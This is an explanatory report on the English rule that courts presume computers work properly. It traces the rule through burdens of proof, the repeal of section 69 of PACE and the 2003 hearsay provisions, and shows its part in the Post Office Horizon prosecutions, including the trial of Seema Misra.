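# The presumption that computers are reliable, and its extension to AI evidence and AI monitors

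## What it means to presume that a machine is right

In England and Wales, a criminal court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This is a rebuttable presumption, which this report calls the presumption of reliability. Sarah Sackman, the minister who signed the foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), described it in lay terms as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. The rule drew public attention after courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local post office branches, on figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The ministry's review also covers evidence generated by artificial intelligence (AI). Outside the courts, employers, banks and public offices act on machine outputs every day, though no rule of evidence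 requires them to presume that the machine is right.

Suppose a shop cashier closes her till at the end of a shift. According to the till's report, the drawer should hold £1,940, made up of a £100 float and £1,840 in cash sales. The manager counts the drawer, finds £1,740 and keys that in, and the till prints a shortfall of £200. The cashier denies taking any money. There is no camera and no witness. The shop might sue her for the £200, or she might be prosecuted for theft.

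Either way, somebody has to prove that she took it. The duty to prove a fact to the required standard by the end of the case is called the legal burden. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears it for every element of the offence, except where the defence is insanity or a statute puts the burden on the defendant (Lexis+, a legal reference service). A civil court requires a fact to be more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities"), while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges now explain to juries as being sure. A survey reported in *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) suggests that jurors may well hear "sure" as "absolutely certain", so the standard they apply may differ from the one in the textbooks. Even so, a court that thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that the cashier took the money should find for the shop in the civil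 case and acquit her in the criminal one.

The evidential burden is much smaller. It requires a party only to produce enough evidence on a point to make it a live issue. A defendant who claims self-defence, for instance, has to point to some evidence of it but doesn't have to prove it. The prosecution must then disprove the claim.

A presumption lets a court treat a fact as established when nobody has offered evidence of it. Many presumptions apply only once a party has proved a basic fact. For example, if a party proves that nobody who would have heard from a man has done so for seven years, the court will presume that he is dead. The presumption of reliability requires no basic fact, as Mason (2021) notes in *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures*, citing the legal scholar Katie Quinn. A shop relying on its till's records need not first prove that it had the till serviced, or that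 the model has a good record. Presumptions are meant to save "the time and expense of proving the obvious", as a New Zealand judge quoted by Mason put it.

Lawyers also distinguish a printout's admissibility (whether the court may consider it at all) from its weight (how much it counts if the court does). Official guidance is not quite consistent about which of them the presumption concerns. *Computer evidence*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, treats a computer's reliability as a matter of weight. *Computer Records Evidence*, from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, does not separate the two. It says that the court presumes the computer was working, and that the record is "therefore admissible". The difference matters to the cashier because, if reliability affects admissibility, a strong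 enough challenge to the till keeps the printout from the jury. If reliability affects only weight, the jury sees the £200 figure anyway and decides how much to rely on it.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

*Cumulative vignettes*, a set of invented courtroom scenes in the same book as Mason's chapter, includes one in which a barrister's opponent relies on the presumption to get some spreadsheets admitted. The barrister asks what "reliable" means. He suggests that it could mean that these are the right spreadsheets and nobody has tampered with them, that they work, that the software underneath them works, or that the staff who typed in the figures made no mistakes. These amount to three claims: the record is authentic, meaning that it came from this system and nobody has altered it; the system was operating properly; and the statement it produced is true.

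A till report can be authentic but wrong. In a hypothetical case, the printout in court is the one the till produced that evening, and nobody has altered it. But the till's program has a fault: when the shop's network drops out, it sends the last sale again and counts it twice. One £200 cash sale went through during an outage, so the report includes an extra £200 that was never in the drawer. Checking the printout for tampering won't reveal this error.

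A till can also produce a false record when it works perfectly. Suppose that on the same shift a colleague covering a break rang up a £20 sale as £220. The till correctly added up what he keyed in, and again the drawer looks £200 short. The record is authentic and the system operated properly, but the statement is false. Design mistakes can produce the same result. If whoever specified the till's software told the programmers to count a certain kind of voucher as cash, the till is following its specification every time it gets the drawer total wrong. It is unclear whether that counts as "working properly", since, as Mason points out, no court has given authoritative guidance on what the phrase means.

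A machine can also produce correct output when it is not operating properly. A till whose clock is an hour slow has a fault, but its arithmetic may be fine. In 1997 the House of Lords considered a breath-testing machine with a slow clock and held that a malfunction matters only if it affects how the computer processes, stores or retrieves the information used to produce the statement in question.

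Engineers do not use "reliable" in any of these senses. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) cite the international electrotechnical definition, under which a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a stated period and in stated conditions. They call that "absolute perfection" and say they know of no non-trivial software that can be shown to meet it. In practice, software engineers estimate the chance of failure over a period of use. That estimate covers many transactions, but a court wants to know whether the system failed on one particular occasion.

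The presumption covers only the middle claim, proper operation. Getting from there to truth takes an ordinary inference, which people tend to make without noticing. Mason and Seng, in *The foundations of evidence in electronic form*, use the example of an electronic record that A owes B money. The record proves only that a debt was recorded, and a court has to infer the debt itself. In practice, according to the lawyer David Allen Green in *Computer says guilty* (2023), the court will accept a recorded shortfall as evidence of an actual one unless the defendant can show that the computer was not operating correctly. Even an actual shortfall doesn't establish theft, because the cashier may have given a customer too much change, or someone else may have taken money from the drawer.

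A cashier whose till double-counts has to rebut the presumption, but one who thinks her colleague keyed in the wrong amount does not. The second cashier can agree that the till worked and still deny that any money went missing.

### What the presumption changes in court

The presumption lets the prosecution submit the printout without first proving that the till was working. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explained how this works in a 1997 report that Ladkin and colleagues quote. The party relying on the computer need not lead evidence that it was working properly "unless there was evidence that it may not have been". If there is such evidence, that party must prove that the computer was working properly, beyond reasonable doubt if it is the prosecution and on the balance of probabilities if it is the defence. The cashier therefore bears an evidential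 burden, meaning that she must first point to evidence that the till may not have been working.

In principle, a defendant needs to say very little to rebut the presumption. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that casting "some doubt" on the evidence should be enough. The Law Commission took nearly the same view. In a passage that Mason quotes in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, it accepted that a defendant may know nothing about how the machine works, and said it could then "take very little" to rebut the presumption.

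Courts have sometimes required much more. In a 2017 case about a breath-testing machine, the defendant sought documents about the device, saying he had drunk too little to be over the limit. Sir Brian Leveson held that the defence also had to explain how the machine could print an apparently normal result that was badly wrong, and how the documents might help to show that it had. Otherwise, he reasoned, every driver who claimed to have drunk little could demand proof of reliability, and the presumption would be gone. The ruling concerned disclosure (the duty to hand over relevant material to the other side) for a type of device with official approval, so it does not settle what a cashier must do to challenge a till's records. But if a court applied the same reasoning to her, saying "I did not take the money" would not be enough. She would have to explain how the till could have gone wrong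 before she could see the records that might reveal a fault.

Other cases could help the cashier. Mason cites a 1999 decision to show that a driver's lack of any sign of drunkenness can itself indicate that the breath-testing machine was not working, so evidence from outside the machine may be enough. The cashier might show that the drawer came up £200 short on a day when she was on holiday, or that the shop installed a software update that morning. It also matters when the defence raises the point. In *R v Coultas*, phone records suggested that a driver had been texting when she hit and killed a cyclist. Her lawyer suggested on appeal that a network fault could explain the records. Lord Justice Rix accepted that the prosecution would have had to deal with the point if the defence had raised it earlier, but by the appeal it was too late.

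Ordinary descriptions of the rule also differ on what a challenger must show. The CPS says rebuttal takes "evidence to the contrary". The Ministry of Justice says the challenger must show that the software "may not have been functioning correctly", while Green says the defendant must show that it was not. In the June 2022 briefing *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, the court treats the computer as working perfectly unless someone can show *why* that is not the case, which seems to require a diagnosis of the fault. These are summaries and should not be read like statutes. But showing that a computer was not working is very different from showing that it may not have been, especially for someone who has never seen its inner workings.

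If the cashier meets that threshold, the shop or the prosecution must prove that the till was working, but fairly thin evidence may be enough. The CPS guidance mentions a House of Lords decision that a store detective was competent to produce a store's till rolls, because she knew how the tills operated and could say that the computer had given no trouble. *Cumulative vignettes* includes a cross-examination of a similar witness, a hotel sub-manager who has brought printouts of telephone calls. He does not know what the system's remote access feature is, what the latest software update did or when it was installed. He trusts the system because no guest has complained about a bill. Testimony like this can rule out obvious faults, such as a till crashing every afternoon, but not faults that go unnoticed, such as a till counting a sale twice.

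Whether the cashier has an evidential or a legal burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose one expert finds a fault in the till, another finds none, and the court cannot choose between them. If the cashier had only an evidential burden, she has met it, and the shop has failed to prove that the till was working, so the court cannot rely on the printout. If she had the legal burden, she has failed to prove the fault, and the court can still rely on the printout. Mason argues that English judges have in effect come to impose a legal burden, though the rule calls for only an evidential one. Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* likewise describes a burden that has in practice shifted to the defendant. A presumption can also be impossible to rebut. In *Kemsley v DPP*, Lord Justice Buxton described the statutory approval of a breath-testing device as "conclusive"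 of its correctness.

Even where the presumption stands, magistrates and juries do not have to convict. Lord Goddard, then Lord Chief Justice, said in a 1950 speeding case that magistrates "need never accept any evidence if they do not believe it". In a theft trial, the prosecution still has to make the jury sure of guilt, and the jury can accept every figure on the printout but acquit because it believes the cashier.

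### Presuming without a rule

Now suppose the case never reaches court. The manager reads the till report, deducts £200 from the cashier's wages and dismisses her. He says he will reconsider if she can show that the till was wrong. No rule of evidence required him to do this. This is an institutional presumption, a practice of acting on a machine's output and leaving the affected person to disprove it.

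The manager's informal presumption is harsher on the cashier than the courtroom rule in almost every respect. In court, the legal burden stays on the other side, there is a standard of proof, and the judge is independent of the shop. In the manager's office, nobody has fixed how much evidence would be enough, and the person deciding is the one who bought the machine. The cashier has already lost her job when she starts looking for evidence, and the shop holds most of it. Mason observes that only the party holding the digital data can fully understand whether the computer behind it deserves trust. In litigation, she could at least ask a judge to order the shop to hand the data over.

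Disputes over cash machines show the same thing with more money at stake. A customer finds a withdrawal she did not make. The bank's log shows her card and her PIN, so the bank refuses a refund and she has to sue. The log may be authentic and may record the transaction perfectly. Mason explains that the question is how a thief got into the network or cloned the card, and that a customer will struggle to find enough evidence of this to shift the burden.

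The two kinds of presumption also reinforce each other. A shop that trusts its till investigates the cashier, not the till. If the matter later reaches court, there will be no evidence of a fault, because nobody looked for one, so the legal presumption will apply. This may help to explain why, as the lawyer Graham Smith noted and Mason reports, there are hardly any reported cases outside road traffic law in which a party expressly relied on the presumption. Mason warns against concluding that nobody uses it. A lawyer whose opponent has no evidence against the printout has no reason to mention the rule.

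## How English law came to presume that computers work

The presumption of reliability began in road traffic cases. In *Nicholas v Penny* (1950), a police officer followed a car at a steady distance and read its speed off the police car's speedometer. The prosecution offered no evidence that anyone had tested the speedometer, but the Divisional Court, which hears appeals from magistrates on points of law, held that magistrates could convict on the reading. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), a civil claim about a collision at traffic lights, the Court of Appeal held that a court should presume that such lights are working properly unless there is evidence that they are not.

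In *Castle v Cross* (1984), the Divisional Court applied the rule to the Intoximeter, a breath-testing machine with a computer inside, and let the prosecution rely on its printout. The court approved a sentence from the textbook *Phipson on Evidence*, which says that courts will presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. Another textbook, *Cross on Evidence*, confined the presumption to instruments of a kind commonly known to be in working order more often than not. According to the Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), the judges noticed the difference but never considered whether Intoximeters were of that kind. A later edition of *Cross* argued that some limit of this sort was necessary.

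By 1950 speedometers had been in ordinary use for decades, and most drivers had some idea how often they went wrong. *Phipson*'s version applies the presumption even to a machine that nobody in the courtroom has encountered before. Mason still maintains that the presumption properly covers only classes of instrument that courts have accepted as generally trustworthy.

### Section 69 and the store detective

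In the same year as *Castle v Cross*, Parliament gave computers a stricter rule of their own in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) grew out of proposals that a law reform committee had made in 1972. It barred a party from using a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless that party showed two things:

- there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer;
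- the computer was operating properly at all material times or, if it was not, the fault was not one that could affect the production of the document or the accuracy of its contents.

The section also allowed for further conditions in rules of court. PACE did not define "computer".

If the cashier with the £200 shortfall had stood trial in 1990, the prosecution would have had to meet both conditions before the jury saw the till report. It could have done this with a signed certificate from someone whose job put them in a position to know about the till, or by calling a witness. If the defence disputed the evidence on this point, the judge would have held a separate hearing, a "trial within the trial", where the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the conditions were met. If several computers had produced the evidence, the prosecution had to prove that each was reliable.

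*R v Shephard*, which the House of Lords decided in December 1992, settled who could give evidence that a computer was working properly. The prosecution had relied on a store detective and till rolls to show that the shop had not sold the goods in question. Lord Griffiths held that section 69 required the prosecution to produce evidence that the tills had worked, so it could not presume that they had. But he thought it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert". It would usually be enough to call a witness who knew what the computer was required to do and could say that it was doing it properly.

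The ruling kept the duty to prove reliability but made it very easy to meet. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, argues that the ruling made section 69 ineffective as a safeguard. Some people thought so at the time, including Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner whose letters to the trade press Christie quotes. Turner wrote in January 1993 that the law would now follow the dictum "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true".

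Section 69 could still defeat a prosecution. *Cochrane* concerned withdrawals from a cash machine that paid out only if a bank's mainframe computer confirmed the customer's PIN. The prosecution offered no evidence that the mainframe had been working, and the Court of Appeal set aside the conviction. In a 1995 case at Isleworth Crown Court, the prosecution's evidence came from three types of computer. During the trial it emerged that these were linked to machines in four English towns or cities and one in Oklahoma. The Law Commission heard that the court spent 15 to 20 hours of the five-week trial on satisfying section 69.

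In *McKeown*, a breath-testing machine had a slow clock, but expert evidence showed that this had no effect on the alcohol reading. The Divisional Court still held the reading inadmissible, because nobody could prove that the machine as a whole had been working properly. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1997. Lord Hoffmann also remarked that one "needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly, a view that Mason, quoted by Christie, considers extreme.

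### The case for repeal

By then the Law Commission was close to recommending the repeal of section 69. In 1994 the Home Secretary had asked it to review the law on hearsay in criminal trials. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. The review covered computer evidence because so much hearsay was now stored on computers, and the subject took up ten pages of a long consultation paper.

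Some of the Law Commission's complaints were about drafting. One concerned *McKeown*, which the House of Lords had not yet reversed. Another was that section 69 kept out a printout that a party handed to the court, but did not apply if an expert relied on the same printout to reach a conclusion or a witness used it to refresh their memory.

Another complaint was that networks were making it impractical to examine everything a computer did, and therefore to certify it. The party who wanted to use a document had often received it from someone else and knew nothing about the machine that made it. The Commission also thought that section 69 addressed the wrong problem. It cited Colin Tapper, an Oxford authority on computers and evidence, for the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from mistakes in data entry. For example, proof that a till was working would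 not reveal that someone had keyed in £220 instead of £20.

The Commission also worried that defence lawyers would put up "smoke-screens", meaning questions about the fallibility of computers in general that had no bearing on the document in the case. Judges had told it that determined advocates cross-examined the prosecution's computer experts at great length.

The Commission proposed to admit computer documents and treat doubts about the computer as a matter of weight. Scotland, New Zealand, the United States, Canada and parts of Australia had no separate scheme for computer evidence, and the Commission knew of no problems there. But it noted in footnotes that some Canadian courts had admitted bank records only on proof that the computer system was reliable, and that Queensland and Victoria imposed special conditions. Once section 69 was repealed, the prosecution could rely on the rule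 in *Castle v Cross*. The Commission saw "no reason why it should not apply to computers".

The paper did acknowledge the difficulty for defendants, who might never have owned or operated the computer and might face trial years after it produced the record. It said they could apply for disclosure, and if the prosecution did not have the information either, the judge could exclude the evidence as unfair under section 78 of PACE. The paper gave readers only two options, keeping section 69 or repealing it and relying on the presumption, and did not consider whether something better could replace it.

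Prosecutors were pleased, and the Post Office (1995), which brought its own prosecutions, wrote twice. In July the head of its criminal law division described section 69 as "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine is in working order. In October the Post Office explained that many sub-postmasters now did their accounts on a computer that often nobody else used. If it prosecuted one of them for theft or false accounting, the accused was frequently the only person who could give the evidence that section 69 required. Without an admission or other direct evidence, the prosecution might fail for that reason alone. Christie objects that a sub-postmaster who merely used such a system could not have certified that it worked. The October letter doesn't mention the possibility that the accounts might be wrong.

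The Crown Prosecution Service (1995) also wanted repeal, and called section 69 "frankly, a source of difficulty". It agreed that incorrect data entry was probably the main problem with computer evidence, but added that, in its experience, software faults, hardware faults and tampering were "not without significance". The Department of Trade and Industry (1995) wrote that it generally agreed with the Commission's proposals on hearsay. The Inland Revenue and BT also complained about section 69.

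The final report came out in June 1997 and recommended repeal without replacement. It listed five problems with section 69, though the House of Lords had just solved one of them, which arose from how the section was read in *McKeown*. The argument about smoke-screens had largely disappeared. The Commission reported that the vast majority of those who addressed the point agreed with it.

David Ormerod, then a law lecturer at Nottingham, doubted that the presumption would extend to cases in which computer evidence was central. The Commission called this the most cogent argument against repeal. Ormerod relied on *Dillon v R*, an appeal about a prison officer accused of negligently letting prisoners escape. The Privy Council had held that the prosecution could not simply presume that the prisoners were in lawful custody, because courts will not presume facts that are central to an offence. On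 that principle, a court could hardly presume that a computer's figure was correct when a theft charge rested on that figure alone.

The Commission replied that courts had often let Intoximeter readings prove the central element of a drink-driving charge. It said that *Dillon* concerned a different presumption, that officials have acted properly. Christie points out that the consultation paper had relied on this "presumption of regularity", and thinks that once the Commission stopped relying on it, it had only bare assertion left. This goes too far, since *Castle v Cross* was directly about a machine. But the Commission's precedents were about roadside devices, and it gave little reason to apply them to a company's accounting system.

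It also expected courts to apply the rule so that nobody was convicted merely because the defence had failed to produce evidence of malfunction "which it was in no position to adduce" (quoted by Mason). Parliament did not write that safeguard into the repeal.

### Did the Commission misrepresent its experts?

Christie, a software tester and former IT auditor, accuses the Commission of misunderstanding or misrepresenting the experts it cited, and Mason has repeated the accusation. It concerns the experts' earlier books, articles and reports, not their replies to the consultation. The Commission's account of the support it received in those replies is accurate. In their published letters, the Post Office and the CPS both asked for repeal, although only the Post Office expressly asked for a presumption.

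Christie asks whether nobody who responded to the Commission had mentioned the nature of complex software. The CPS had warned about software faults in the same passage in which it asked for repeal. Yet by Christie's count, the Commission's 1997 report uses the word "software" only once, in a quotation from a judge, and refers to problems with drink-driving evidence eight times.

The accusation is strongest in Tapper's case. His remark about data errors comes from a 1991 article, in a passage criticising section 5 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968, which governed computer records in civil cases. Tapper thought section 5 "extraordinarily lax" because it admitted records without asking whether the person who supplied the information could have known it to be true. If most errors come in with the data, courts should examine the data more closely, but the Commission concluded from the same premise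 that courts could stop checking the machine. Tapper's remark does support the complaint that section 69 tested the wrong thing, but it does not support removing the test without replacing it.

The Commission cited a second article by Tapper for the problem of recipients who cannot vouch for a computer, but he was again discussing civil cases. Three pages later, he described the outcome under section 69 as "satisfactory in the case of criminal proceedings". The Commission's papers gave no indication of this.

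Christie gives too little room to a point in the Law Commission's favour. In 1987 Tapper contributed to a study for the Treasury by Stephen Castell, a computer consultant. The Commission quoted Tapper's view from that study that worries about altered records should affect the weight given to evidence, and that blanket conditions on admissibility were the wrong way to deal with them. On the narrow question of whether to keep an admissibility test, the Commission could fairly count him as an ally, at least as of 1987.

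Castell's report recommended "immediate consideration" of repealing section 69, but went straight on to say that repeal "should not be in isolation". It proposed an official body to draw up standards for designing, securing and managing computer systems. The Commission quoted his criticisms of section 69 and left out the condition. Castell told Christie that the Commission had misrepresented his reports.

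The Commission also quoted *The Computer in Court*, a 1982 book by the barrister Alistair Kelman and the computer specialist Richard Sizer. They observed that a manager who testifies that a large computer was working properly is giving an opinion, and may not know enough to form one. They therefore wanted courts to require a seven-part statement covering, among other things, how the software had been tested, who had updated it and how the particular printout was produced. Kelman publicly opposed the repeal in 1998, and he too told Christie that the Commission had misrepresented his position.

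The Commission quoted its experts accurately on what was wrong with section 69 but left out what they wanted done about it, a serious fault in a paper that offered its readers no third option. Christie also infers that the Commission had wanted repeal from the start, and considers no other conclusion credible, but the documents do not establish this. The Commission's task was to simplify the rules on admitting evidence, and lawyers reading with that aim in mind could have skipped the engineering proposals in good faith.

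### Repeal, and a presumption with no statute behind it

The government accepted the advice. In December 1998 Lord Williams of Mostyn, a Home Office minister, described the Commission's report as "thorough and comprehensive" (Hansard, 1998). In June 1999 his colleague Paul Boateng moved the repeal of section 69 in a House of Commons committee, in a debate that Christie reprints. Boateng complained that everyday till receipts needed certificates and that the prosecution could hardly certify a computer that belonged to the defendant. He added that section 69 also bound defendants, so it could exclude a computer record that would clear an innocent person who had no means of proving that the machine worked.

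Boateng joked that people could rely only on their eight-year-old children to explain a home computer. An opposition member joked back about employing eight-year-olds in the passport office. Nobody asked about software errors, and the committee agreed to the clause.

It became section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, under the heading *Removal of restriction on use of evidence from computer records*. Its one sentence provides that section 69 "shall cease to have effect" and contains no presumption. The repeal took effect on 14 April 2000, according to the annotated text of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*.

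The repeal of section 69 revived the presumption. In *Shephard*, Lord Griffiths had stopped the prosecution from relying on it only because section 69 imposed a positive duty to prove that the computer worked. Without that duty, the common law (judge-made law) applied to computers as it did to other machines. The government's explanatory notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* explain this, and describe the presumption and its rebuttal much as the Commission had.

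Explanatory notes are not law, however, and the existing cases gave the presumption only limited support. *Ex parte Osman*, a 1990 extradition case, was the closest the Commission could find to a ruling on a large commercial system. The judges thought that if a bank or stockbroker had kept a long printout among its records, and the printout showed no internal sign of malfunction, it "may be legitimate to infer" that the computer had functioned correctly. This is an inference a court may draw, which is weaker than a presumption it must apply.

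Parliament repealed section 69 without enacting a replacement, although the Ministry of Justice now writes that it "was replaced with" the presumption. No statute sets out what counts as a computer for this purpose, what "working properly" means or how much evidence a challenger needs, so Parliament left those questions to judges.

Civil law had already changed in the same way. Section 5 of the 1968 Act admitted computer records only on certain conditions, including that the computer had been operating properly. In a 1993 report on civil hearsay, the Commission concluded that "it is not possible to legislate protectively" about computer evidence. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 then abolished the hearsay rule in civil cases and repealed section 5. Civil courts now weigh a computer record much as they weigh any other document, and a party can invoke the common law presumption. Mason, who represented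 a bank's customer in *Job v Halifax*, recalls that the presumption came up in closing speeches in that case.

### What the 2003 Act added

The Criminal Justice Act 2003 implemented the wider recommendations on hearsay from the Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* project. Two of the Act's provisions matter for computer records, and which one applies depends on where the information came from.

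Section 117 deals with business records. It admits a statement in a document if someone created or received the document in the course of a trade, business, profession or other occupation, and if the person who supplied the information had, or may reasonably be supposed to have had, personal knowledge of it. Anyone who passed the information along must also have received it in the course of their work. Extra conditions apply to documents prepared for a criminal investigation or trial. The court can still exclude a document if its reliability is doubtful given its contents, the source of the information, or how someone supplied the information or created the document. If the cashier's supervisor typed into the shop's incident log that she had seen the cashier pocket a £20 note, section 117 would govern the entry, because the computer merely stored a person's words. Under the earlier law, the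 prosecution would have had to satisfy both section 69 and a similar test for business documents.

Section 129 covers representations of fact "made otherwise than by a person". If the accuracy of such a representation depends on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly, it is inadmissible unless the party relying on it proves that the information was accurate. The till's calculation that the drawer should hold £1,940, for example, depends on the amounts the staff keyed in. The prosecution must prove that those amounts were right, so the cashier whose colleague rang up £20 as £220 does not have to show that the till was faulty.

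A prosecutor might answer that the sales entries are the staff's own statements and are admissible as business records under section 117. That would be easier, because section 117 requires the colleague to have been in a position to know the price, but does not require proof that he typed it correctly. The cashier would then have to argue that the record's reliability is doubtful, or persuade the jury to give it little weight. Who has to prove what can therefore depend on whether the computer stored a statement or computed it, a distinction that is even harder to draw for the output of an AI system.

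Section 129(2) preserves an existing rule, "the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated". Without this subsection, a court could reject a breath-test reading because nobody had proved that the technician who calibrated the machine entered the right values. This is the closest the 2003 Act comes to stating the presumption of reliability, but it refers only to how mechanical devices were set and doesn't mention computers or whether their programs work.

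None of this helps the cashier whose till counted a £200 sale twice. The staff keyed in everything accurately, so the prosecution can satisfy section 129. The error arose inside the program, and only the common law presumption governs errors of that kind.

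## What the presumption did in the Post Office prosecutions

Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, could make errors of that kind. Fujitsu supplied the system, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. Staff entered every stamp sale, pension payment and cash deposit at a Horizon terminal, and the software calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the result. If the count was below Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay it.

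A shortfall could appear without any money leaving the branch. In the Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, one terminal could fail to pick up messages from another, so staff could record the same incoming cash transfer twice. Horizon's records then showed more cash than the branch actually had.

Sub-postmasters had to sign off their accounts before starting the next period. Many who could neither explain a shortfall nor afford to pay it entered the amount of cash that Horizon showed they should have, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. When auditors later counted the cash and found the shortfall, the Post Office could allege theft as well. The *Introduction* to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's first volume says that between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office used Horizon data to prove that branches had suffered actual losses "which could only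 be explained by theft, false accounting or fraud".

The inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people across the UK were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Saunders Law's *Here's What You Won't Find in the Post Office Inquiry Report* gives a figure of 1,019 people prosecuted over the same years, almost 80% of them by the Post Office and the rest by other prosecutors, including the Crown Prosecution Service.

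### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. In January 2008 auditors found it almost £75,000 short. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and at first blamed dishonest staff for the losses. The day before her trial was due to start in 2009, she read an article in *Computer Weekly* about sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for their shortfalls. According to the *Briefing Note on Trial Transcripts in R v Seema Misra*, which the inquiry published, this led her to blame Horizon in her defence. The court postponed the trial until October 2010.

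Seema Misra's lawyers instructed a computing expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, who wrote several reports on how Horizon might have gone wrong. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, responded to them for the prosecution. He had already formed a view of Misra, and in an email of 1 March 2010 he told the Post Office lawyer Jarnail Singh that she had seen an article and "decided to jump on the bandwagon" (Jenkins 2010, in *Seema Misra case study*).

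Three days later, in an *Email from Gareth Jenkins to Charles McLachlan* (2010), Jenkins reported that he now had the branch's logs of more than 431,000 transactions from December 2006 to December 2007. The logs covered less than half of the roughly two and a half years that Misra had run the branch. The Independent reported from the inquiry that Singh had asked Jenkins that month for the "shortest span" of logs that would "disprove or rebut" McLachlan's conclusions. Warwick Tatford, the barrister who prosecuted Misra, told the inquiry that the email was "disastrous".

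Even a complete set of logs would have shown only what Horizon had recorded, but McLachlan wanted to know how the system worked and where it had failed before. At a hearing before Judge Critchlow on 7 May 2010, the defence produced his request for material about the central Horizon computers. The prosecution's *Regina Misra attendance note for the case listed on 7/5/2010* describes this as "a mountain of material". Prosecuting counsel refused to disclose any more and said the defence would have to ask the court for an order. McLachlan had estimated that the work would take him 42 hours, and Critchlow called this a complete waste of public money.

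The prosecution did disclose one bug, Callendar Square. In his witness statement to the inquiry, Tatford writes that he made sure of this, asked for enquiries at Fujitsu about any others, and told Jenkins of his duty to be frank. Jenkins disputes that anyone properly explained an expert witness's duties to him, and the *Closing Submissions on Behalf of Gareth Jenkins* (2024) put his conduct in the context of much wider failures by the prosecutors. The defence never learned of a second bug, the "receipts and payments mismatch", though Jenkins had written a note about it in September 2010, a few weeks before the trial. That bug affected Horizon Online, the version that was replacing the one Misra had used, so it could not have caused her shortfall. But it would have helped the defence show that Horizon's accounts could go wrong without the user knowing.

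The prosecution also did not tell Misra about other defendants who were blaming Horizon. In December 2009 Jacqui Smith, then an MP, wrote to the Post Office's chief executive about a constituent, Julian Wilson, and pointed to similar problems in Misra's case, in another sub-postmaster's and at Falkirk. Duncan Atkinson KC, the inquiry's independent expert on prosecutions, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that if an MP could see the connection, it should have been even more obvious to those handling the cases. He found no evidence that they had considered disclosure across cases.

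The trial opened on 11 October. The published transcript, *Regina v Seema Misra* (2015), shows that Tatford described Horizon to the jury as robust but not perfect. He called an auditor, two investigators, the postmaster who took over from Misra, and two witnesses from Fujitsu, including Jenkins. Jenkins explained the Callendar Square bug and said he had found no sign of it in West Byfleet's records. McLachlan could describe ways the software might have failed but could not identify a failure at Misra's branch.

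On the sixth day of Seema Misra's trial, with the jury out of the room, her barrister told the judge that he would make a submission about "the abuse and the computer" (Crown Court at Guildford, *Regina v Seema Misra*, 2010). A judge can stop a prosecution on finding that it is an abuse of process, but Judge Stewart allowed this one to continue.

According to the journalist Nick Wallis (2015), the judge pointed out to the jury in his summing-up that the Post Office had offered no evidence of theft apart from the missing money. He also asked the jury whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of post offices. They convicted her unanimously on 21 October. She was pregnant when she went to prison in November to serve a 15-month sentence. Singh wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would dissuade others from "jumping on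 the Horizon bashing bandwagon", a phrase much like one Jenkins had used to him in March.

### What the courts later found

In 2016 a group that grew to 555 people, most of them sub-postmasters, brought a civil claim against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The two sides' experts had compiled a table of 29 suspected bugs. Fraser's appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists them with the years in which they affected branches. He found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010 and so throughout Misra's time at West Byfleet, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor was better but still had a significant number of bugs.

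Fujitsu had recorded such problems all along in a database called the Known Error Log, which told support staff how to recognise a fault and what to do about it. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log in the civil case, and its counsel had called it a red herring, but Fraser relied on it heavily.

Fraser described the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was sound as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. This finding was damaging even where nobody had tampered with the data, because the prosecutions assumed that everything in a branch's accounts had come from the people who worked there.

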